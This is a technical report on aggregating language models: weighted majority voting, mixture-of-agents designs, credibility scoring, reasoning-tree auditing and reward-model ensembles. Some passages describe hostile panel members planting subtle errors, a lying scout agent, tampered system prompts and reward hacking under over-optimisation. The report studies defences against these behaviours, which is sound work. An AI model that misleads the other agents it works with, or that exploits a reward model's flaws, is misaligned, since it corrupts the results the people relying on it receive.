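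The hourly check costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. It works only where the provider returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter do. It also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, so a detected change is a reason to rerun the labelled questions.

A model's reliability can also change while the model itself stays the same. A model that gets 95% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions right drops from 80% to 65% overall if chemistry grows from one third of the questions to two thirds.

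Finally, somebody may tamper with one of the combined models. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation). Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, analysed a simple way of learning whom to trust from a stream of yes-or-no questions:

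1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind "yes" and behind "no", and return the answer with the larger total.
3. When the correct answer arrives, multiply the weight of every member that was wrong by a factor $d$ between 0 and 1. Leave the other weights alone.
4. Use the new weights for the next question.

Littlestone and Warmuth call the factor β, but this report calls it $d$ because β already stands for the all-wrong rate. Here are five rounds with three members and $d = 1/2$.

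| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Answers of A, B, C | Weighted vote | Correct answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, no, no | no, 2 to 1 | yes | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | yes, yes, no | yes, 1.5 to 0.5 | yes | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | no, yes, yes | no, 1 to 0.75 | no | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | yes, no, no | yes, 1 to 0.375 | no | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
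| 5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | yes, no, no | yes, 0.5 to 0.375 | yes | 0.5, 0.125, 0.0625 |

The weighted vote was wrong twice, a plain vote would have been wrong three times, and A, the best member, was wrong once. In round 4, A outvoted B and C because of its good record, although they were right. Each weight is $d$ raised to the number of mistakes the member has made, so B's three mistakes give it a weight of 1/8.

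### The mistake bound

Littlestone and Warmuth prove a limit on how many mistakes the weighted vote can make. Their proof tracks the total weight, which starts at $n$ for $n$ members. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, and the update multiplies that weight by $d$. Each mistake therefore multiplies the total by at most $(1+d)/2$, which is three quarters for $d = 1/2$. After $M$ mistakes, the total is at most $n\big(\frac{1+d}{2}\big)^M$.

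But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best member, which is $d^m$ if that member has made $m$ mistakes. Putting the two facts together and solving for $M$ gives

$$M \le \frac{\ln n + m \ln(1/d)}{\ln\big(2/(1+d)\big)}$$

With 10 members, $d = 1/2$ and a best member that errs 5 times, the numerator is 2.303 + 3.466 = 5.768 and the denominator is 0.288. The result is 20.05, so the vote makes at most 20 mistakes. About 8 of these come from not knowing at the start which member is best, and the other 12 come from the best member's mistakes, at 2.4 each. Doubling the panel to 20 members adds only 2.4 mistakes to the bound.

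The bound holds for every sequence of questions, including one chosen by an opponent. Unlike Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weights, it doesn't assume that the members err independently, so it still holds when some of them are near-copies of each other.

The limit is weak, however, when even the best member is often wrong. If the best of 10 members errs on 200 of 1,000 questions, the limit is 489 mistakes, hardly better than flipping a coin. Whatever the value of $d$, the limit is at least twice the number of mistakes the best member makes. It describes the worst case, in which members holding slightly more than half of the weight are repeatedly wrong, and real panels should usually do much better.

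A randomised version has a tighter bound. It picks one member at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and returns that member's answer. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives the limit on its expected number of mistakes:

$$M \le \frac{\ln n + m \ln(1/d)}{1-d}$$

In the same example with $d = 0.9$, this is 234 mistakes, an error rate of 23.4% compared with 20% for the best member. Only one member has to answer before the system responds, but all of them must answer eventually so that the program can update their weights.

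### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee compares the vote with the best single member in hindsight, but a good committee can beat its best member. Three independent members that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by plain vote. After 100 questions, two such members typically differ by six or seven mistakes through luck alone. With $d = 1/2$, a member with two fewer mistakes than each of the others outweighs them combined, so the weighted vote mostly copies the current leader and scores about 70%. With $d = 0.99$, a lead of six or seven mistakes changes the weights by only about 6%, so the members still vote almost as equals.

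*Online Mixture of Experts* raises this objection against EXP4, an established method that converges to the best single member. The paper's alternative learns each member's accuracy from scored answers and looks for the subset whose unweighted majority vote is right most often. If errors are independent, the best subset consists of the most accurate members, so the program only has to choose how many to include. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.75, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6, a vote of the top three is right 86% of the time, compared with 84% for all five and 80% for the best member alone.

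The best penalty also depends on how long the system runs. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a test with five agents in which a penalty equivalent to $d \approx 0.6$ worked best over 100 rounds and one equivalent to $d \approx 0.9$ worked best over 1,000 rounds. The choice mattered little over 100 rounds, because the best and worst settings differed by less than 0.01 in average loss per round.

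Differences between subjects are a bigger problem. The three specialists in physics, law and medicine are each right on 66.7% of all questions, so matching the best single member gives about 67%, while following the right specialist on each question gives 90%. Keeping a separate set of weights for each subject fixes this. Each set is then measured against the best member in that subject, and learning who that is adds at most about four mistakes per subject for three members and $d = 1/2$.

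### Letting a member recover

The best member can also change over time. Suppose that after 100 questions A has made 10 mistakes and B has made 30. Then A's provider replaces the model, and from that point A is always wrong and B is always right. With $d = 1/2$, A has to make 20 more mistakes before B's weight catches up.

Littlestone and Warmuth's variant for this case keeps each member's share of the total weight above a minimum. It reduces a member's weight only if that weight is above $f/n$ of the total, where the designer chooses an $f$ below one half. With two members and $f = 0.1$, B's share can never fall below 2.5%. A's weight is then at most 39 times B's, so six mistakes by A are enough for B to overtake it.

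The floor makes the guarantee looser. With 10 members, $d = 1/2$ and $f = 0.1$, each period in which one member is best adds at most 24 mistakes, plus 3.1 for each mistake that member makes during it. Without a floor, the numbers are 8 and 2.4, but they apply only to a single member that is best over the whole sequence. *Tracking the Best Expert* generalises such bounds from counting mistakes to other measures of loss.

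Another way to forget is to multiply the weight of old results by a constant factor $\gamma$ after every new question. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a result loses half of its influence after 69 questions, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ after fewer than seven. Faster forgetting makes the estimates noisier. The record carries as much information as $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ equally weighted results, which is 199 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 19 for $\gamma = 0.9$. For a member with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 points with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 9 points with $\gamma = 0.9$.

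### A reliability memory for language models

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, combine this kind of forgetting with weights that depend on the question. Their system represents each question $x$ as a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ of length 1, and stores one table of numbers per member, which it updates whenever a correctness label arrives. Leaving out a constant factor, the table yields this score for member $i$ on a new question:

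$$s_i(x) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{a_t}\, c_{i,t}\, \big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_t)\big)^2$$

The sum runs over past questions $x_t$. The label $c_{i,t}$ is +1 if the member was right and −1 if it was wrong, and $a_t$ is the number of questions since $x_t$. The squared term measures similarity, so a past question with a similarity of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1. A member that was mostly wrong on similar questions gets a negative score, so its vote counts against its own answer.

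The program can send the question to the member with the highest score or use the scores as voting weights. It can also feed the memory into a central model that reads the members' answers and assesses whether each one is reliable. With a central model, the system also uses a second table that records which members tend to be right or wrong together.

Feng and colleagues trained the system on 2,963 maths, document-lookup and coding tasks. They tested it on six benchmarks from other areas with three small members (Gemma-3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) and five central models. After each prediction, the system received the correct labels.

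| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random member | 54.9% |
| Best single member | 57.5% |
| Plain vote | 59.1% |
| Member with the highest memory score | 60.7% |
| Vote weighted by memory scores | 60.9–61.0% |
| Central model without memory | 56.0–60.0% |
| Central model with memory | 59.9–61.3% |
| Best member for each subtest, chosen in hindsight | 60.8% |

The memory scores alone beat the plain vote by less than two points, and the best central model with memory beat the plain vote by 2.2 points. The scores do about as well as a table of the best member per subtest, which suggests that they mostly capture differences between kinds of task. Matching the table is still useful, because the memory learned during the run, whereas the table was built with hindsight. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of questions with labels from 5% to 100%.

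The memory helped most when the member that the central model usually favoured stopped being reliable. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed which members were reliable in 90% of the cases. The smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept choosing the same member and scored 46.2%, but with the memory it scored 71.1%. When the change affected half of the cases, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models, for example from 68.9% to 66.0% for the largest. Feng and colleagues describe this as the memory faithfully recording ambiguous evidence, but when the record is mixed, the central model's current judgement is a better guide.

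### Credibility scores against hostile members

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, designed their weights for panels in which some members try to mislead the others. Every member starts with a credibility $C_i$ of 0.5. After each question, the program updates it:

$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1 + \eta\, k_i\, r)$$

Here $r$ is a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of the group's answer, $k_i$ is the member's contribution to that answer, and $\eta$ sets how fast credibility changes. If $\eta = 0.1$ and a member contributed 0.5 to a completely wrong answer, its credibility drops from 0.5 to 0.475. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads the discussion and estimates the contributions. A coordinating model then writes the group's answer using the credibility scores.

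In the main experiments, three of the five members were told to insert subtle errors. When the members were based on Qwen2.5 and talked to randomly chosen partners, the scores raised accuracy on school maths problems from 65% to 75.5%. The scores also helped in most other set-ups, but in one they lowered accuracy by 7 points. Without discussion, they raised accuracy on the maths and multiple-choice tests by 2 to 6 points.

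On school maths, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores, even when most members were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the hostile members sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which a real attacker would probably be less likely to do. They also found that the judge made more errors when estimating contributions to long calculations.

The method's accuracy depends on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small model Llama 3.2 (3B), accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the system solved 16% or 12%, depending on which models communicated with each other, while a single small model had solved 32% before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving such tasks directly to a stronger judge may be more effective.

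Each model can also judge the others for itself. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every agent checks the messages it receives and keeps counts of each other agent's good and bad behaviour, with older behaviour counting for less. With three hostile agents out of five, the paper's system, RAPS, scored 83.0% on MMLU with these reputation counts and 33.3% without them. The agents had no answer key, but the underlying model gets about 82% of these questions right by itself, so it could probably recognise most of the planted errors. The checks would be much less reliable on questions that the model finds hard.

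### When agreement stands in for the correct answer

Many systems never receive the correct answer. An easy substitute is to treat the group's answer as correct and penalise the members that disagree. EMS uses this method to build the records that determine which models it asks first. When the group is wrong, the method rewards members for sharing the mistake.

Suppose model A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. B and C, two versions of one model, always give the same answer and are right on 75%. A's errors are independent of theirs. B and C outvote A whenever they disagree with it, so the group's answer is always theirs.

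| Member | True accuracy | Agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 100% |
| C | 75% | 100% |

A agrees with the group when all three are right (0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%) or all three are wrong (0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%). A therefore gets the lowest score, although it is the most accurate member. It loses weight on the 30% of questions where it disagrees, even though it is right on three quarters of them. If the updates used the correct answers instead, they would penalize A for about 10 mistakes per 100 questions and each of the others for about 25. A would soon decide every question, which would raise the panel's accuracy from 75% to 90%.

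Adding a fourth member as good as A may not help. The first time A and the new member both disagree with B and C, the vote is tied two to two. If a coin flip breaks the tie in favour of B and C, the weights of A and the new member fall to 0.5 each, and B and C win every later disagreement.

Real panels share enough mistakes for this to matter. In the test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, the best model was right on 19 more questions than the 15-model vote, so scoring by agreement would have penalised it for at least 19 correct answers. *STRIVE* (2026) reports a worse case, in which five weak judges assessed 30 items on plausibility. Their majority vote was right on 33% of the items, and the best judge on 47%. Using that vote as the answer key would give too much weight to the wrong judges.

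Agreement can also affect a system that checks answers in other ways. A RAPS agent also collects reports about another agent from those that have dealt with it. If a report differs too much from what the receiving agent already believes, it counts against the reporter. The first agent to catch a trusted agent cheating could therefore lose trust for reporting it honestly.

The safest remedy is to obtain some correct answers, for example by having a person check a random sample. With fifty checked questions a day, a fall in a member's accuracy from 90% to 70% would show within a day. A fall to 85% would take about four days to show, because the standard error drops to 2.5 points only after roughly 200 answers.

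## Having a model read the answers and write one

Learning which members of a panel to trust requires known correct answers, which many panels lack. A mixture of agents can work without them by passing the members' answers to another language model, which reads them and writes the final answer.

### Layers and calls

In the layered design of Wang and colleagues, a program builds each layer's prompt from the previous layer's answers. The text that goes into layer $i+1$ is

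$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} A_{i,j}(x_i) + x_1$$

where $A_{i,j}(x_i)$ is what model $j$ in layer $i$ writes after reading $x_i$, the symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for listing the answers under the instruction to merge them, and $+\,x_1$ appends the original question. A model in the third layer therefore sees the second layer's answers but not the first layer's. The prompt numbers the answers without naming the models or giving their track records, so the final model has to judge each answer by its text.

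With six models and three layers, this takes 13 calls, six in each of the first two layers and one in the last. The two-layer version takes seven. It cost about $0.0085 per question, while the three-layer version cost $0.0315, nearly four times as much for less than twice the calls. A likely reason is that the models in the extra layer also have to read the earlier answers. If each answer has 500 tokens, the final model in the two-layer version reads 3,000 tokens of answers, and a third layer adds six models that each read 3,000. The user also has to wait for every earlier layer to finish before the first word appears.

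### What the original system gained

Wang and colleagues mainly used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4's own. After a correction for answer length, six open models in three layers won 65.1% of the comparisons. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, won 57.5%, and WizardLM, the best of the six on its own, won 51.3%.

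The mixture's lead depended on the test and on the correction for length. Without that correction, WizardLM alone won 62.3% of comparisons and the mixture won 59.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the mixture scored 77.4%, ahead of every model in it but behind GPT-4o at 79.2%.

The method still raises such scores with newer models. Wen, Wei and colleagues (*Attention-MoA*, 2026) reran it with five models from 2025 and got 88.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 73.5% for the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own variant, in which the models also criticise and revise one another's answers, reached 91.2%. With five models, the first layer of that variant alone takes 36 calls: five answers, 25 comments, five revisions and a summary.

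Gains are smaller on questions with a right answer. In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the two-layer version with the original six models.

| Test | Best member | Mixture of agents |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday instructions) | 51.3% | 59.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 93.9% |
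| CommonsenseQA | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 94.1% | 94.3% |

Part of the difference is that most of the tests with right answers left little room to improve. Another part may be that the instruction asks for a comprehensive reply, and a judge model may prefer such replies even when they are no more correct. Wang and colleagues found that the mixture's answers were wordier than those of its final model working alone.

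### How this differs from a vote

Suppose a shop sells three crates of 12 bottles at $2 a bottle and takes 10% off. Model A works out that the bottles cost $72, then subtracts $10 and answers $62. Model B miscounts the bottles, gets a total of $52, correctly takes 10% off and answers $46.80. Model C stops at $72. Voting would select a wrong answer, since all three are wrong. A model that reads all three can take the $72 from A and the 10% discount from B to get the correct answer, $64.80.

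The final model's implicit weights can change with every question, as a trained gate's do, but nobody can read them directly. Wang and colleagues looked for them indirectly by measuring how many short phrases the final answer shared with each member's answer. The overlap tended to be larger for answers the judge preferred, but the correlation was weak. Another way to look for the weights is to delete one member's answer, run the final model again and see what changes, which takes one more call per member.

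Because the final model can write an answer that no member gave, its accuracy can exceed $1-\beta$, the limit that the all-wrong rate sets for votes and routers. It can also fail where a vote would not, by spoiling an answer on which all the members were right. If $k$ is its accuracy on questions that at least one member got right, and $c$ is its accuracy on the rest, its total accuracy is

$$(1-\beta)\,k + \beta\,c$$

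In the maths test that Chen gave to 67 models, every model missed 5.2% of the problems (β), and the best model was right 83.6% of the time. If a final model solved 30% of the problems that every member missed, it would gain only 1.6 points. It would still have to be right on 87% of the problems that at least one member solved to beat the best single model, and on 98.4% of them to exceed the 94.8% limit. Its accuracy therefore depends much more on recognising a correct answer among wrong ones than on finding correct answers that no member gave.

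The choice of final model makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues gave the same six answers to different final models, the scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 ranged from 41.5% with DBRX to 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B. WizardLM, the best model at answering on its own, scored 52.9% as the final model, hardly more than it scored alone.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Wang and colleagues concluded that different models make better proposers than repeated samples from one model. In the two-layer version, six different models scored 61.3% and six samples from Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%. But in their own results, six samples from WizardLM scored 63.8%, more than the six different models.

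Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, turned this into a method called *Self-MoA*, which keeps the instruction and the final model but fills the first layer with samples from the single best model. With six samples from WizardLM, it scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

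They also tried three small models, each best on a different benchmark: a general model on MMLU, a coding model on CRUX (predicting what short programs do) and a maths model on MATH. They tested 13 mixtures, each with six answers from two or three of these models.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture on each test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% | |
| Best mixture overall | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
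| Six samples from the coding model | | | | 59.7% |
| Six samples from the matching specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |
| One answer from the matching specialist | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |

The general model wrote the final answers in every row except the last. Li and colleagues compare the best mixture with six samples from the coding model, which was the best of the three models on average, and the mixture scores 0.35 points higher. That comparison is fair for a system that does not know what kind of question it has received. But one call to the matching specialist, with no final model, beat all 13 mixtures on average. On MATH, one call also beat six samples from the same specialist combined by the general model, probably because the general model was much worse at maths.

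Li and colleagues measured the separate effects of quality and variety across about 70 sets of proposers. Quality was the proposers' average accuracy, and variety was roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for variety. So variety helps, but adding it usually means including weaker models.

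Chen removed most of that disadvantage by using six models that each scored between 74% and 86.5%. The study compared groups of three different models with three samples from the best one, and the mixed groups led by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen split the samples in 60 different ways, and the lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points, so the result does not depend on the split. But every split used the same questions, and with at most 200 of them, 2.7 points is about five answers. On a maths test, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

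The two results are consistent. In Chen's test, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models. Three samples are therefore equivalent to about 1.15 independent votes, and three models to about 1.63. This advantage of using different models is useful as long as the others are nearly as good as the best one. The six-model mixture didn't meet that condition, since its models' individual scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 ranged from 25% to 53%.

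Whether a mix of models beats repeated samples from the best one depends on how accurate the other models are. Suppose the best model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a vote among three of its samples is right 81% of the time, because the samples mostly repeat one another. If two other models with independent errors replace two of the samples, and each is also right 80% of the time, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 74.4% of the time. The mixed vote is more accurate than the three samples when the other two models are each right more than about 68% of the time. Real models share errors, so the real threshold would be higher.

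Chen seems to have counted votes on multiple-choice questions in this test, as in Chen's other tests of trios, whereas Li and colleagues had a model write the final answers. So the 2.7 points are weak evidence of how well a final model would use the variety. Li and colleagues' results for similar models are mixed. On MMLU, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each right about 66% of the time alone. Combining six samples from Qwen gave 69.0%, three from each gave 70.7%, and six from Llama gave 71.3%. The mixture was a good choice for somebody who couldn't tell in advance which model would be better to resample.

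### Writing a new answer or picking one

A final model could also pick the best of the members' answers and return it unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared this with writing a new answer, using the same final model for both, and writing a new answer did much better.

In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) found the opposite. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to fiction. In one arrangement, three judge models compared the answers in pairs and picked the winner. In another, Claude Sonnet wrote a combined answer. The same three judges then scored each result against a single answer from Opus, with 0.5 meaning a tie.

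| Arrangement | Score from the same judges | Score from independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges pick among three different models | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Judges pick among three answers from Opus | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| The three models vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Sonnet writes a combined answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The first column makes picking look better than it is, because the judges were grading their own choices. Independent judges still ranked picking among different models first and writing last, but the gap between the two was less than half as large. The comparison also puts writing at a disadvantage. Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, had to rewrite an Opus answer well enough to beat another Opus answer, while a judge that picks can leave a good answer unchanged.

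Maryanskyy and colleagues use a simple model to explain when variety pays. Let $M$ be the average quality of the members' answers, $O$ the average quality of the best answer to each question, and $s$ the picker's skill, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. The result has quality $sO + (1-s)M$. A mixed panel therefore beats the best single model, with quality $\mu$, when

$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

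If the members average 70, the best model scores 80 and the best answer per question averages 90, the picker has to close half of the distance between a random choice and a perfect one to match the best model. This calculation is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Wang and colleagues, because it assumes that writing a combined answer involves no skill at picking ($s \approx 0$) and that repeated samples from one model leave nothing to pick from. Self-MoA's rise from 53.1% to 65.7% contradicts both assumptions. The evidence suggests that a weak writer can ruin strong answers, and that anyone who builds such a system should test it against returning the best model's answer unchanged.

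### Reading the reasoning

A final model can only repair an error like the one in the shop example if it sees the members' reasoning. If the members return "$62", "$46.80" and "$72", those answers alone don't show how to get $64.80. The version of the mixture-of-agents prompt in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) therefore includes each member's reasoning with its final answer, and allows the final model to agree with one response or use the reasoning to reach a better answer.

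*Beyond Consensus* argues that the model writing the final answer should read the members' complete reasoning even when they all agree. It reports that the final model solved some problems on which the members had agreed on a wrong answer, by combining correct steps from different attempts. Its method uses a single model and rewords the question without changing its meaning, so that the model reasons differently each time. Rewording left the errors as correlated as before, so it did not help a majority vote, but it gave the final model more varied steps. The method beat panels of different models on science, competition maths and programming, which agrees with Self-MoA.

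Overturning unanimous answers is risky, because they are usually right. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, 90.9% of the unanimous labels on the MNLI test were correct. At that accuracy, a final model that wrongly overturned 2% of the correct labels would have to fix 20% of the wrong ones to break even. *Beyond Consensus* reports that helpful corrections consistently outnumbered harmful ones. Its method also gives the final model the majority's answer as a starting point to refine, which should limit the damage. However, the final model has to run on every question, even when the members agree. EMS saves calls on those questions because it stops asking members once the vote is certain.

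### Auditing the points where the reasoning splits

A model that reads several long solutions in full uses a lot of computation and can easily miss the one line that matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, direct a model to that line.

Suppose five agents answer the question about the bottles. All of them reach $72, then three subtract $10 and two take off 10%. A vote returns $62. Yang and colleagues' system, AgentAuditor, first splits each solution into single steps and arranges them in a tree. If a step is similar enough in meaning to one that another agent has already taken, the two share a place in the tree. Otherwise, the step starts a new branch. Here the tree has a single trunk up to $72, then splits into two branches.

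At the fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses a branch. It checks each branch's facts, arithmetic and logic, the conditions in the question, and any assumptions the branch introduces. The system follows the chosen branch to the next fork and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches and choose between them at the end, so that one early mistake doesn't eliminate the right branch.

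Yang and colleagues replaced the last step of four existing multi-agent systems, all built on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four systems and four tests, a majority vote was right 56.3% of the time, a model that judged the solutions without the tree 55.8%, and AgentAuditor 59.5%. AgentAuditor beat the vote by 1.0 to 2.1 points on MMLU and by 3.9 to 5.7 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, but it still solved no more than a quarter of the AMC problems.

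The gains came from questions that only a minority of the agents answered correctly, where a vote always fails. AgentAuditor found the right answer to 65.35% of these questions in GSM8K and 81.82% in AMC. The AMC figure probably comes from only a few questions, since 9 out of 11 and 18 out of 22 both round to 81.82%.

The comparison slightly favours the auditor in two ways. Yang and colleagues trained it on problems with known answers, whereas a vote needs no training. When the surviving branches disagree, the auditor may also solve the problem itself and pick the branch that matches its answer, which amounts to an extra attempt.

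The auditor reads a short excerpt at each fork on its path, so the extra computation depends on how often the agents diverge and is almost zero when they all reason alike. But AgentAuditor always returns an answer that some agent gave, so the limit $1-\beta$ still applies to it. It could not be right in the first version of the shop example, where the agents answered $62, $46.80 and $72.

### Following the majority and losing the exception

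A final model that is given the same answer five times may favor it for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues describe this bias in ordinary language models used as auditors, which may choose the popular branch even when the evidence for it is weaker. They countered it by training on examples in which the number of supporters did not reveal the right branch. A simpler remedy is to show the final model each distinct answer once, without a count. This discards useful information when the members make independent errors, so it works best for panels of nearly identical models.

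Agents that talk to one another before answering have a related problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that, unlike human teams, teams of language models that organised their own work consistently failed to match their best member.

Combining texts can also drop a detail that only one member supplied. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) follows marked details through a chain of agents. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini combined plans from three agents. One plan required the system to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal information. The combined plan covered the servers and the data flow in detail but left out both requirements. In another case, one of two inputs contained a rule that its author had labelled a critical security constraint, and the combined version omitted it. A majority vote would have lost these details too, but the combined plan looks complete, so a reader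 has no reason to go back to the inputs.

Disagreement can vanish in the same way. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that a model aiming for a coherent text can blur an unresolved conflict into vague wording and so report an agreement that does not exist. It proposes that the system release a combined answer only if it can trace that answer to its sources, and otherwise return a report of the conflicting positions and the missing evidence. Microsoft's Model Council protects the reader more simply, by keeping both models' reports whole.

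### When one agent holds the deciding fact

In most of the tests so far, every member has the same question and information. Agents that search the web or read different documents may each know something that the others don't. Social psychologists use *hidden profile* tasks to study this situation in groups of people. As *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) explains, some facts go to everybody and others to one member each, and the members don't know which are which. The group can find the best option only by sharing the private facts.

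Anthropic ran such an experiment on AI agents for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all held favoured a wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. According to Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs. The exception was Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose groups were right about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren say that nobody knows why. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) reports 400 runs per model, enough to rule out luck as the reason for a gap that large.

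So the agents could work out the answer but did not pool the information they needed. The three agents without the deciding fact outvote the one that has it. Scoring the agents by how often they agree with the group would make this worse.

A mixture of agents that passes on only conclusions would fail for the same reason. If the agents also pass on their evidence, including facts that seemed unimportant to them, the final model is in nearly the same position as the single agent with all the facts. When the documents are short enough for one model to read, giving them all to that model is simpler. Azhar and Warren's own test suggests that blending loses ideas as well as facts. When they combined several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

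A dissenting answer can also be false, so a final model that always trusted the dissenter would be easy to mislead. In a companion experiment, an agent received route reports from four scouts, one of whom lied some of the time. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the agent had no information about which scouts were reliable, but could catch a lie by comparing reports because they partly overlapped. Newer models seemed to do better at this. The post objects that a real system may have many more sources, some of which could agree on a false story. If two scouts told the same lie about a stretch of road that only one honest scout had seen, the agent would see a two-to-one majority for the lie.

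## Using a panel to train or check another model

A panel can also judge another model's answers. Developers use these judgements to train that model or to decide which of its answers to release.

### Reward models

A reward model is a program that scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. In the usual version, an answer that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons.

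There are two common ways to use the scores. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *over-optimisation*. Combining several reward models helps if they overrate different answers.

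### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three reward models give answer A the scores 7, 7 and 7, and answer B the scores 10, 10 and 3.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 7.67 | B |
| Median | 7 | 10 | B |
| Minimum | 7 | 3 | A |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 7 | 6.58 | A |

The last rule lowers an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write it as

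$$R(q,a) = \bar{R}(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(q,a) - \bar{R}(q,a)\big)^2$$

where $R_i(q,a)$ is the score that reward model $i$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$, $\bar{R}$ is the average over the $k$ models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. B's variance is 10.9, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.06 makes A win.

Which answer should win depends on why the third model gave B a 3. If it detected an invented reference that the others missed, the minimum is right. If it simply scores long answers too low, the minimum makes a good answer lose because of one member's flaw. The minimum protects against overrating as long as at least one member scores the answer correctly, but an unfairly low score from any member can also make the result too low.

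The minimum and the median also need scores with a common zero point, and reward models' scores don't automatically have one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same number to all of a model's scores for one question changes none of its preferences. If the third model's scores were 5 points higher, it would give A 12 and B 8, still a 4-point lead for A. But the minimum would now be 7 for A and 8 for B, so B would win. B's average would still be 0.67 points higher than A's, as before. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a training term that pulls the scores in each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

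### Why accuracy measured before training misleads

Constant reliability fails more badly here than anywhere else, because training makes the answers that a reward model overrates more common.

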